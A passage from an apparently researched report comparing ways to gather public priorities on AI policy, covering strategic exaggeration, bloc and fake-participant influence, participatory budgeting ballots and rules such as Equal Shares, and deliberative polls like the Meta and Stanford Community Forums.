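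Even under the rescaled medians, four-fifths of the answers were dishonest. Many of these lies didn't hurt the people who told them, because about 60% of all answers were the best reply to honest answers from everyone else. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. So a rule that removes most of the reward for lying doesn't guarantee honest answers. The rescaled medians still gave participants results closer to their ideals, with an average payoff of 39.3 units per round, compared with 33.3 under the mean.

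The experiment probably overstates how much people would exaggerate in a public consultation. Each participant had one-fifth of the influence, saw the result after every round and earned money for moving it. Someone who answers once, alongside thousands of others, has little to gain from exaggerating and no chance to practise. The first-round figures are therefore more relevant than the later ones, though most people misreported in the first round too. An organised campaign is more like the participants in later rounds, because it can work out the best answer once and send it to all its members.

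Casella and Sanchez studied people with real political opinions. In 2016 they recruited 647 Californians on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them vote on four propositions being prepared for the state ballot, about bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Each person also played a token game, dividing 100 points among the propositions according to their importance. The researchers chose not to reward these answers, because a bonus for points placed on the winning side would have tempted people to favour the propositions whose outcomes were least in doubt.

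They then randomly assigned participants to one of two voting systems. With *storable votes*, each person had one regular vote on every proposition and a bonus vote to add to any one of them. The other was a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which people chose between four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and a single vote of weight 2. Voting on only one proposition therefore reduced a person's total weight from 4 to 2. To give the choices consequences, the researchers promised that if a proposition passed, they would give $250 to an organisation supporting it.

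About 74% of people with a bonus vote used it on the proposition they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, although their own points implied that only 24% should have. The quadratic rule discouraged concentration less than the theory predicts.

This excess could be a misguided attempt to gain influence, but it could also have more innocent explanations: casting one vote takes less thought than casting four, and the points may have understated how strongly people felt about their favourite issue. The excess doesn't seem to have made quadratic voting worse than majority voting. Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections by repeatedly drawing participants from their sample and using the votes those participants had actually cast. On average, quadratic voting captured about 64% of the benefit that majority voting had missed, as measured by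 the points, although the differences between systems were not statistically significant.

*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003), an earlier laboratory study, similarly found that people cast more votes when they cared more, but not in the amounts that the equilibrium predicted. The results were still almost as efficient as the theory predicted. People seem to follow the broad logic of these systems without calculating the best strategy.

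The incentive to exaggerate is stronger when participants represent organisations. Software companies use the 100-dollar test, in which customers or departments divide an imaginary $100 among possible features. *An industrial case study on distributed prioritisation in market-driven requirements engineering* concerns a related process, in which marketing offices around the world help set priorities for a program's next release. Each office has reason to overstate its own market's needs and to give nothing to a popular feature that other offices will support anyway. Companies and campaign groups that answer an AI consultation have similar reasons.

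Concentrated answers alone don't prove that anyone is exaggerating. A person who puts 100 tokens on liability may sincerely want nothing else. An organiser could estimate how much participants exaggerate by telling some of them, chosen at random, that the mean will decide the result and telling the others that a strategyproof rule will. If the first group's answers were more extreme, strategy would be the likely reason, though the organiser couldn't identify which individuals had exaggerated.

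### The influence of a bloc

One person's exaggeration has little effect on the result of a large consultation, but a group's can change it considerably. Suppose 1,000 people answer the cybersecurity question, and the four priorities receive equal averages. A campaign then brings in 100 more people, who give liability the highest value the format allows and the other three priorities the lowest.

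| | Tokens, from 0 to 100 | Ratings, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for every priority before the campaign | 25 | 4 |
| Campaign's answer for liability | 100 | 5 |
| Campaign's answer for each other priority | 0 | 1 |
| New average for liability | 31.8 | 4.09 |
| New average for each other priority | 22.7 | 3.73 |
| Gap | 9.1 tokens | 0.36 points |
| Gap as a share of the full range | 9.1% | 9.1% |

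The gap is the same share of the range because the campaign makes up 9.1% of participants (100 of 1,100) and each member creates the widest possible gap. The fixed total gives no extra protection here.

Ratings may still be easier to reorder because honest ratings tend to bunch near the top. Suppose the original 1,000 people give defense an average rating of 4.6 and liability 4.4, a gap of 5% of the range. After the campaign, liability leads 4.45 to 4.27. In a token game, the same people might give defense 35 tokens and liability 20, a gap of 15% of the range. The campaign would narrow this to 31.8 against 27.3, leaving defense ahead.

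In general, a bloc can overturn a lead if the ratio of its members to other participants is greater than the lead as a share of the range. With 1,000 other participants, a bloc would need more than 50 members to reorder these ratings and more than 150 to reorder the tokens.

The advantage of tokens can disappear when the list is long. With 20 options, each gets only 5 tokens on average, and the top two might be 2 tokens apart. A bloc of 21 people could reverse their order. This is another reason to keep the list short, or at least to avoid ranking options by small differences on a long one.

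The fixed total does limit a campaign that wants to promote several options. If the 100 members wanted to raise both liability and standards, they would have to give each 50 tokens, and the gap between these and the other two priorities would be 4.5% of the range. With ratings, they could give both a 5, and the gap would still be 9.1%.

Medians respond to blocs differently. If 100 of 1,100 participants give liability the maximum, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest answers to about the 55th. That could be a large change if honest answers are spread out. But people favour round numbers, and if many of the answers around the middle are exactly 25, the median may not move at all. Proportional rules offer less protection, because they deliberately give a minority its share. If each of the 1,100 participants wanted to fund only one option, a bloc of 100 would be entitled to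 9.1% of the budget for its choice.

Another weakness of quadratic voting is that people can save credits by coordinating. Suppose Lena wants to cast 10 votes for standards and Marek wants to cast 10 for tools, each spending 100 credits. If both instead cast 5 votes for each priority, the totals stay the same but each person spends only 50 credits. With 100 credits each, they could both cast 7 votes for each priority, raising each total from 10 to 14. Coordinating this way doesn't help with equal-price tokens. If Lena and Marek each split 100 tokens evenly between the two priorities, each priority would still receive 100 in total.

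Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting. Earlier analysis had assumed that people would be willing to pay more for the good of their group. Georgescu and colleagues consider a stricter condition, that nobody pays more than before and at least one person pays less. Lena and Marek's deal easily meets this condition, so it would appeal even to selfish people, though each still has to trust the other to keep it.

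### Fake and organised participants

A bloc could also consist of fake participants. AI agents can fill in online questionnaires, and one person running many of them could create the 51 participants needed to reorder the ratings above. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this.

Common checks on data quality are a poor defence against AI-generated responses. Casella and Sanchez added a fictitious fifth proposition to their survey and told readers not to choose any of the answers. They removed 28 of the 647 participants when cleaning the data. A check like this catches people who don't read carefully, but an AI system that processes every word of the questionnaire can easily follow the instruction.

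An organiser could also search for suspicious patterns, such as a hundred identical allocations, but a manipulator can disguise them and lose very little influence. Suppose the 100 fake participants give liability anywhere from 80 to 100 tokens, with an average of 90, and scatter the rest among the other priorities. The gap they open falls only from 9.1 to 7.9 tokens. A cap on how many tokens one option can receive would be more effective. With a cap of 50, a bloc could open a gap of at most 4.5 tokens between liability and a chosen rival. But the cap would also prevent Ana from giving defense the 55 tokens she thinks it deserves.

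Random selection offers stronger protection because it stops campaigns from volunteering their members. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 supporters in a country of 50 million adults. If they all joined an open consultation with 1,000 other participants, they would make up 91% of the answers. A random sample of 1,000 adults would probably include none of them, or perhaps one. However, the people selected may not answer for themselves, since anyone can pass an online questionnaire to an AI agent. Checking identities or holding the exercise in person makes this harder, but costs more and may discourage people who distrust the government or can't travel.

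Organised participants who are real people present a different problem, because their answers may be sincere. If a union's members all put 100 tokens on protecting jobs, deleting their answers as duplicates would silence people with a legitimate interest, but averaging them with everyone else's would misrepresent the wider public. Whoever runs the exercise can avoid both mistakes by using a random sample to estimate public priorities and reporting the open responses separately, with a note of how many follow a campaign's template. Readers can then compare the public's priorities with those of organised groups.

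## What has participatory budgeting shown about different ballots?

Voters in participatory budgeting decide how to spend real money, whereas survey respondents rarely see their answers change anything. Organisers merge residents' proposals, estimate the costs and draw up a shortlist for the vote. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s. By 2019, more than half of the world's schemes were in Europe, according to *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025).

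Organisers choose both the ballot and the aggregation rule, and cities have made very different choices. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists some of them. Rome has let voters select up to three projects and Warsaw up to 15. Gdańsk has given voters five points to divide, and Kraków has had them rank three projects. Officials had little research to guide them, but several studies have since compared the options.

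### Remembering and expressing a vote

Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited about 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote in an imaginary city. Each person saw 10 or 20 projects taken from real elections, a budget of 500,000 and a map showing where they supposedly lived. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six ballots:

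- selecting up to five projects (a K-approval ballot)
- selecting any projects that fit the budget together (a knapsack ballot)
- dividing 100 points among the projects
- ranking all the projects
- ranking all the projects by value for money
- selecting every project that deserved more than a set number of points out of 100

Participants then answered three questions about the task they had just completed, and earned a bonus if they passed. About 77% passed. Those who had divided 100 points failed most often, and those who had ranked the projects did best.

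The comparison isn't quite fair, because one question differed by ballot. K-approval voters had to recognise which one of four projects they had selected. Points voters had to identify the project they had given the most points, which is harder for someone who gave 20 to one project and 18 to another. But people who ranked the projects also had to identify their top choice, and they did well, so the question probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

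K-approval voters also finished fastest and gave their ballot the highest score for capturing their preferences, significantly higher than points voters gave theirs. This is odd, because points contain more information than approvals, as Ana's answers to the cybersecurity question showed. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that the complexity of points put people off, or that participants confused expressiveness with ease. Unlike K-approval voters, points voters also saw what each project would cost, so they had more to think about.

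Yang and colleagues judged point-based ballots more favourably. They had 180 students at Zurich's two main universities vote on 24 projects for their own city, with an imaginary budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. Students could earn up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much of the budget went to projects they had chosen. Each student used all six ballots below, then ranked them in the order they would recommend them to a city.

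| Ballot | Projects supported, on average | Average rank as a recommendation (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank five projects | 5.0 | 2.31 |
| Divide 10 points among the five ranked projects | 4.7 | 2.36 |
| Divide 10 points among all projects | 5.2 | 3.11 |
| Select five projects | 5.0 | 3.93 |
| Divide 5 points among all projects | 3.5 | 4.38 |
| Select any number of projects | 10.6 | 4.93 |

The top two are effectively tied (p = 0.79). Students also thought these two captured their preferences best, followed by dividing 10 points among all the projects. They recommended the ballots they found expressive, almost regardless of how easy they were. Selecting any number of projects was the easiest task but came last.

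The two studies' findings about points seem to conflict, but the studies tested different tasks. With 100 points, people can give one option 13 and another 11, a difference that few could feel strongly about or remember. With 10 points, they have to make coarser choices. Fewer points aren't always better, though, since many students complained that 5 were too few to show what they wanted.

People in the two studies also had different grounds for judging the ballots. Someone who has only used a K-approval ballot may not notice that it doesn't let them express a strong preference. The students had tried the alternatives and, unlike the online workers, knew the city. However, the students all used the ballots in the same order, with the two favourites last, so practice may have helped those two. Students didn't generally find the later ballots easier, though. Neither study tested these differences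 separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

It's also unclear whether ranking is better than points. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues tested several ballots on voting software from Stanford University in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023). Voters generally liked simple methods, but preferred dividing points to ranking a limited number of projects.

A ballot that people find expressive can still produce unreliable answers. In the Zurich study, 34% of students ranked one project above another and then, on the next ballot, gave the higher-ranked project fewer points. They had only five projects to compare and 10 points to divide. If people had 100 tokens to divide, an organiser would have even less reason to treat small differences in one person's answer as meaningful.

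### Budgets on the ballot

K-approval ballots don't take prices into account. Suppose a city has $300,000 and Priya can select one project. She selects a $300,000 sports hall because she thinks it is the best single project, even though she would rather have both a $200,000 library and a $100,000 playground. A knapsack ballot would let her choose both, since together they fit the budget. Reykjavik has used this kind of ballot since 2012 and Madrid since 2016.

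The best evidence on how real voters respond to prices comes from the Stanford software, which local governments, mostly in the United States, have used in more than 150 budgeting processes. Some of them let the researchers add a research ballot after the official one. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) compared K-approval and knapsack votes by the same people in 17 elections. Under K-approval, people selected projects with a significantly higher average cost in 13 elections and a significantly lower average cost in 2. The average gap was about 4% of the budget.

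In 16 of the 17 elections, the K-approval ballot came first and was the only one that counted, so voters may have taken the second ballot less seriously or used it to experiment. But in the one election that reversed the order, K-approval voters still chose more expensive projects, by almost 12% of the budget.

The budget limit itself produces part of the gap. Suppose Omar's four favourite projects, in order, cost $60,000, $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000. With four approvals, he selects them all, at an average cost of $37,500. With a knapsack ballot and a budget of $100,000, he selects the first, has to skip the second and then adds the other two. The average falls to about $33,300, even though his preferences haven't changed.

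Gelauff and Goel checked for this effect by using ranked ballots to work out what each voter would have selected under each limit. In 23 of 31 elections, more voters' selections became cheaper under the budget limit than became more expensive, and the reverse happened in only 2. Seeing the budget also seems to make people more careful. In 6 of 8 elections, voters who used a knapsack ballot selected significantly cheaper projects than their own rankings implied. But the most expensive project each person selected wasn't consistently cheaper under knapsack. It was significantly more expensive under K-approval in 5 of the 17 elections, and under knapsack in another 5.

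The type of ballot can change which projects a city funds. Goel and colleagues compared the winners under K-approval and knapsack ballots in four elections in Boston, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and New York. The average winning project cost between 15% and 27% of the budget under K-approval, and between 10% and 18% under knapsack. These comparisons rely on voters who agreed to fill in a second ballot, which 30% of voters did in Cambridge and only 7% in Boston.

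Cheaper winners aren't necessarily better, so Goel and colleagues showed other voters random pairs of projects and asked which would bring the community more benefit per dollar. They then scored each set of winners by the share of comparisons that agreed with it minus the share that disagreed. In Cambridge, knapsack winners scored 0.40 and K-approval winners 0.30. In Boston the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test may also favour knapsack, because both the question and the knapsack ballot direct voters' attention to cost.

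Knapsack ballots take a little longer to complete than K-approval ballots. In the Boston election, the median time was 70 seconds for knapsack and 61 seconds for K-approval. The abandonment rate was about 4 percentage points higher in elections that used knapsack, but those cities may have recruited less committed voters. When the researchers randomly assigned people to a second ballot, fewer abandoned the knapsack ballot than the ranking ballot.

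### When knapsack voting is strategyproof

The previous section's proof that knapsack voting is strategyproof assumes that voters judge a result by how much money is in the wrong place, that the city can fund part of a project, and that the city must spend the whole budget.

Partial funding matters because voters can otherwise back a project they don't want in order to leave enough money for one they do. Suppose a city has $100,000 and funds only whole projects, in order of votes, skipping any it can't afford. A $70,000 bridge and a $60,000 clinic are tied for first place, and the tie-break favours the bridge. A $40,000 playground is third. Nadia wants the playground and a $60,000 library extension that has no chance of winning. If she votes honestly, the bridge wins and leaves $30,000, which is too little for the playground. If she votes for the clinic instead of the library, the clinic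 wins, the city can no longer afford the bridge, and the playground gets the remaining $40,000.

This trick would fail if projects could be partly funded. The clinic would get $60,000 and the bridge would get the remaining $40,000, so the playground would get nothing either way.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only voters acting alone. Goel and colleagues give an example in which two voters would get nothing they want by voting honestly, but each gets half of what they want if they agree to back one of each other's projects. A campaign could organise the same exchange among thousands of people.

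### Funding by votes or by equal shares

Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out, which researchers call the greedy rule. The main alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

Suppose 100 people vote on how to spend $100,000, so each controls $1,000. Sixty live north of a river and forty live south of it.

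| Project | Cost | Supporters | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern park | $60,000 | All 60 northerners | Funded | Funded |
| Northern car park | $40,000 | 55 of the northerners | Funded | Not funded |
| Southern playground | $40,000 | All 40 southerners | Not funded | Funded |

Under the greedy rule, the north gets everything. Under Equal Shares, the park's supporters each spend their full $1,000 on the park and have nothing left for the car park. The 40 southerners still have $40,000 between them, which pays for the playground.

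In real elections, the method often leaves money unspent. A common solution is to pretend that each voter has slightly more money and rerun the calculation until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. If voters divide points instead of approving projects, supporters who gave a project more points pay more of its cost.

The choice of ballot seems to affect the results of Equal Shares less than those of the greedy rule. Fairstein and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 voters from each group in their experiment and calculated which projects would win. With Equal Shares, nearly the same projects won whichever ballot people had used, while the greedy rule's winners often changed.

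Some of this stability may come from the projects' prices rather than voters' preferences. The projects cost from 8,000 to 350,000, and the researchers' version of Equal Shares favoured those with a low cost per vote, so expensive projects rarely won. Even a rule that ignored votes and funded the cheapest projects would be perfectly stable.

The Zurich study is less open to this objection, because every project cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs and the main version of Equal Shares didn't favour cheap ones. Switching from one ballot to another changed the result for an average of 1.7 of the 24 projects under the greedy rule and 1.1 under Equal Shares, so Equal Shares still had a modest advantage. Most of the ballots also produced similar vote totals, but letting people select any number of projects spread support more evenly and made the favourites harder to identify.

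Yang and colleagues also showed the students two simulated results without naming the rules behind them. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the Equal Shares result 3.61 for fairness and the greedy result 2.99. The gap widened after they read explanations, even though only 49% of those who read how Equal Shares works said they understood it well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule. People may therefore accept a complicated rule if they like its results, which is mildly encouraging for the moving-phantom rules described earlier.

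### A points ballot in Aarau

In June 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau combined a points ballot with Equal Shares in a real election. The budget was 50,000 francs. Residents proposed more than 160 projects, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, and every district received something. The greedy rule would have funded 7 projects.

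Organisers set the minimum of three projects to discourage strategic voting. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, explains that without it, voters might have put all their points on one project. They could still have given 8 points to one project and 1 point to each of two others, but few did. That suggests most people didn't want to concentrate their points as much as the rule allowed. It doesn't show how many would have given all 10 points to one project if they could. The minimum also prevents voters who sincerely care about only one project from giving it all their points.

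Equal Shares funds more projects, but *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that the method tends to fund less popular ones and is likely to drop one or more of the four most popular. Whether 17 small projects are better than 7 larger ones depends on what they achieve.

Pournaras and colleagues report that Aarau's residents preferred the proportional method, including some who had backed a popular project that lost because of it. Pournaras advocates these methods. The surveys also went from 3,593 respondents before the vote to 808 afterwards, a drop that a neutral researcher would have struggled to avoid too, and people who disliked the process may have been less willing to answer a second time.

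### Who votes

In Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted, a turnout of 12%, which is high for participatory budgeting. Fairstein and colleagues cite turnouts of 1% to 3% in Chicago and, in an extreme case, 0.1% in Germany.

Low turnout does little harm if the people who vote are like those who don't. When Fairstein and colleagues kept a random quarter to half of their voters, the winners under Equal Shares rarely changed. Winners under the greedy rule changed more often, although they were fairly stable with knapsack ballots.

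Some groups are more likely to vote than others. Suppose parents make up 30% of a city's adults and are twice as likely as other adults to vote. They will then make up 46% of voters, and Equal Shares will give them control of 46% of the budget. The rule can represent voters fairly, but it can't account for people who don't vote. Gelauff and Goel warn that voters on the Stanford platform are usually a small part of the eligible population, and that how organisers recruit them can strongly affect who takes part.

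Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe a study of simulated elections with ranked ballots in which one counting method elected centrist candidates more often than another. Most of the difference disappeared when later work added voters who stayed at home or named only one candidate. The stability of Equal Shares needs a similar test, with realistic patterns of abstention.

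Some researchers have considered having AI models vote on behalf of people who would probably abstain. Pournaras reports that proportional methods are less affected by the models' biases and inconsistencies than majority methods are. But a model's ballot is only a guess at what an absent resident wants, and it would be a poor substitute for recruiting a random sample.

### Priced projects and abstract tokens

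Points in participatory budgeting mean something different from tokens in a budget allocation exercise. An Aarau voter who gave 5 of 10 points to a street party with a fixed price of 1,000 francs was showing how much they wanted it to win, not asking the city to spend half its budget on it. But if Ana gives 55 tokens to defense, an organiser may report that she wants to spend 55% of the money on it.

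The findings about the task itself carry over best, because voters who divided points did nearly the same task as people in a token game. They suggest that 100 tokens can be too many to keep track of, at least with 10 or more options. An exercise with four options should be easier, though neither user study tested a list that short. For longer lists, having people choose a shortlist before dividing their tokens is promising, since the Zurich students liked it. However, it discards any weaker preferences for the options they leave out.

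The findings about cost apply to AI governance only if the options have prices. A government could put "hire 50 inspectors to test AI models" on a knapsack ballot with an estimated cost. Liability rules would be a poor fit, since they use so little of the budget that voters might add them just to spend their last few dollars.

There is also less evidence on tokens from real elections than the popularity of participatory budgeting suggests. The Stanford software offers a token ballot, but Gelauff and Goel describe this ballot as mainly a research method, and none of the 124 official ballots in their dataset used it. Cities that use points, such as Gdańsk and Aarau, have given voters 5 or 10 points to assign to projects with fixed costs.

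Equal Shares adds little when people divide money directly. It was designed for projects that must be funded in full or not at all, such as a playground. If an organiser can fund any fraction of each priority, taking the mean of participants' allocations already gives each of 100 participants control of 1% of the budget, though participants can gain by exaggerating their preferences.

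## How do budget exercises compare with deliberative polls?

A budget exercise usually records what people think when they first see the options, while a deliberative poll records what a sample of the public thinks after learning about a subject and discussing it. James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries, according to the online publication Democracy Technologies.

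A typical poll has seven parts:

1. *Random sample.* The organisers recruit people who together resemble the population.
2. *First survey.* Participants give their opinions on a list of proposals before they receive any information.
3. *Briefing.* They read or watch material with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
4. *Small groups.* About ten people discuss the proposals with a moderator.
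5. *Questions to experts.* Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them in front of everyone.
6. *Second survey.* Participants answer the original questions again.
7. *Control group.* Similar people answer both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

In the Stanford lab's online polls, software moderates the video discussions. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin's group, the software runs a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is rude. Group members vote on whether they have discussed a proposal enough to move on.

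### Ratings and tokens after discussion

Participants in deliberative polls usually rate each option separately, so they can support everything they like. In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford lab held a poll on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Participants rated five answers to the question of who should decide how people use the glasses in public. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that, after deliberating, 68% of the 319 American participants supported leaving the decision to users, 39% to governments, 24% to companies and 20% to the AI assistant itself, while 24% wanted no rules. These figures add up to 175%, so participants supported between one and two answers on average. Supporting more than one can be sensible, since users and governments can share a decision, but the ratings don't show how much say participants wanted each to have.

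The organisers could have had the same participants divide 100 tokens among the five. Either question format works with or without deliberation, which gives four possible combinations:

| | Ratings | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing or discussion | Ordinary opinion survey | Ordinary token game |
| After briefing and discussion | Usual deliberative poll | Deliberative budget exercise |

Participants in a typical deliberative poll deliberate and rate each option, while those in an ordinary token game divide a fixed budget without deliberating, so either difference could explain why the results differ. If liability came last in a token game and second in a deliberative poll, the poll's participants may have learned why liability matters, or they may simply have had no reason to give it a low score. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same options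 and randomly assign people to use tokens or ratings, with or without deliberation. Meta's forums compared people who deliberated with people who didn't, and both groups gave ratings. The results can therefore show how deliberation affects ratings, but not whether it reveals priorities better than tokens do.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects (Malkin and Alnemr, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, 2024). The largest series on AI is Community Forums, which Meta runs with the Stanford lab. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab describes a poll it organised on a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care.

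| Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | How AI chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| October 2024 | How AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, should interact with users | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| October 2025 | The Colorado law | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado |
| November 2025 | What AI agents should do, and with what safeguards | 503 in India and the United States |
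| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | 550 in India and the United States |

The newest detailed results come from the American part of the forum on glasses. The table shows percentages before and after deliberation, leaving out people who placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always process their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
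| Users should control when the glasses process and record | 72.5 → 85.5 | 8.5 → 3.4 | 10.0 → 1.9 |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules | 62.7 → 80.4 | 20.6 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 1.7 |
| There should be no rules in public | 35.8 → 24.3 | 47.9 → 64.5 | 8.3 → 0.4 |
| People should decide for themselves in public | 59.2 → 67.9 | 19.0 → 17.9 | 10.7 → 1.7 |

Some of these changes come from people forming an opinion for the first time. In the last row, support rose by 8.7 points while the share with no opinion fell by 9.0, and the average rating hardly changed (from 6.8 to 7.1 out of 10, p = 0.16). In a token game, people with no opinion still have to put their tokens somewhere, and many probably spread them evenly. Deliberation might therefore make allocations less even, though ratings can't confirm this.

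The forum on glasses had a control group, but the published comparison with the participants covers only opinions before the event. That makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from deliberating, because people's answers can also shift when they have thought about a question since the first survey or seen something in the news.

The 2023 forum on chatbots gives a clearer test. One proposal was that chatbots designed as assistants should be able to respond in ways some people might find offensive. Support for it fell by 0.58 points out of 10 in the American control group, which did not take part in the deliberation. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, therefore subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. Their table covers 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 comparisons, of which 30 were statistically significant.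 Chance alone would produce about 7 at the threshold they used. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but in the United States it had a detectable effect on support for only 4 of the 36 proposals.

The clearest changes concerned privacy. Relative to the control groups, participants in all four countries became 0.46 to 1.15 points less willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations without telling them. They became 0.33 to 0.99 points more willing if the chatbot told them and let them delete their history. Each change was significant in three of the four countries. People seem to have distinguished more sharply between two versions of the same practice, as one would hope after a discussion.

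Participants in the later forums also wanted to keep control. In 2024 they preferred to actively choose whether an agent remembers their behaviour, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab. In the 2025 forum, participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if a person had to give final approval, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. These findings could help a company design a product, but they don't show how participants would trade off privacy against, say, spending on cybersecurity.

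### Better-informed priorities

The main argument for deliberation is that people can't set sensible priorities among things they don't understand. People can learn about AI at a short event. At the forum on glasses, the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to hallucinate, or produce false output, rose from 38% to 55%.

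But participants learned more about terms than about how AI works. Only 13% correctly answered a question about the data that language models use, compared with 12% beforehand. Someone deciding how many budget tokens to give to testing models or checking their training data would need to know how AI works. A briefing for a budget exercise would also need to explain what each option costs and how much funding it already gets.

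Discussion may also change how people reason. Fishkin's group draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours from reasoning to be accurate. Kunda concluded that people lean towards accuracy when they think their views will matter and they have to give others their reasons. Someone doing a budget exercise alone on a screen has neither incentive unless the organiser supplies them.

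Some evidence for this comes from a 2021 poll on climate and energy. The research organisation NORC selected two samples of Americans from the same panel, one of 962 people who deliberated and one of 661 who served as a control group. The participants' opinions changed significantly between the first and second surveys on 66 of the 72 questions. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Both groups moved towards a position more common among their opponents, as one would expect if they were responding to arguments.

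However, nearly all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. They could reflect the strength of the arguments or which arguments were in the briefing.

### Influence through the briefing

A control group can't show whether participants learned from a briefing or were misled by it. If an organiser's misleading briefing worked, participants would change their minds and the control group wouldn't, which is the same result that learning would produce. To guard against this, Fishkin and colleagues rely mainly on advisory committees, arguments on both sides and experts who disagree with one another.

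These protections matter a great deal in forums that companies pay for. Meta says it invests in the Community Forums, and it develops the briefing materials with the Stanford lab and outside experts. It also chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved in the 2025 forum on agents. Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing, and some answered participants' questions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. In its launch announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the lab promised the companies a better idea of what users want and greater legitimacy in users' eyes. Those aims give a company reason to listen to the public, but also to want a reassuring answer.

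The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation in all ten national samples from Meta's forums on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. This is a reason for suspicion, but there are innocent explanations too. Many participants tried chatbots for the first time around the event and may have liked them. Participants also became more critical in some respects. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in the United States and Spain. In Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues' poll on government uses of AI, which appears in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants also became more supportive as they learned about AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole.

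The most detailed criticism of briefings concerns citizens' panels, whose members write recommendations together instead of answering a survey. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed two such panels for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. In one of them, held in 2023, the European Commission had 150 people discuss what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether anyone should develop them. The organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. An improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers to participants' questions alongside the experts' real ones. One participant was still asking what the metaverse was in the last working session.

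More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for existing policy. They saw how the organisers narrowed the discussion, but they couldn't measure how much this affected the recommendations without a control group or a second briefing, since some participants may have favoured investment from the start.

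The organiser of a token game can similarly influence the results through the list of options, as the experiments on grouping showed. But an outsider can read a list of four options in a minute, while finding the bias in a weekend of videos, panels and discussions takes much longer. Deliberation has the advantage of letting participants challenge the organiser, for example by asking an expert why an option is missing. But their objection won't affect the survey results if the second survey has to repeat the first one's questions.

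### Dominant speakers

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has warned that online deliberation needs safeguards against "loud or well-resourced voices", according to the editors' introduction to Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The speaking queue and the 45-second limit are meant to provide those safeguards. In the forum on glasses, more than 90% of American participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20% also agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is worrying because the moderator is supposed to be neutral.

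Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. A lawyer can be more persuasive in 45 seconds than a nervous teenager in five minutes, and the first person to suggest a number might anchor the others. Participants' opinions of the discussion can't reveal this, because people may not notice who has influenced them.

### Cost and sample size

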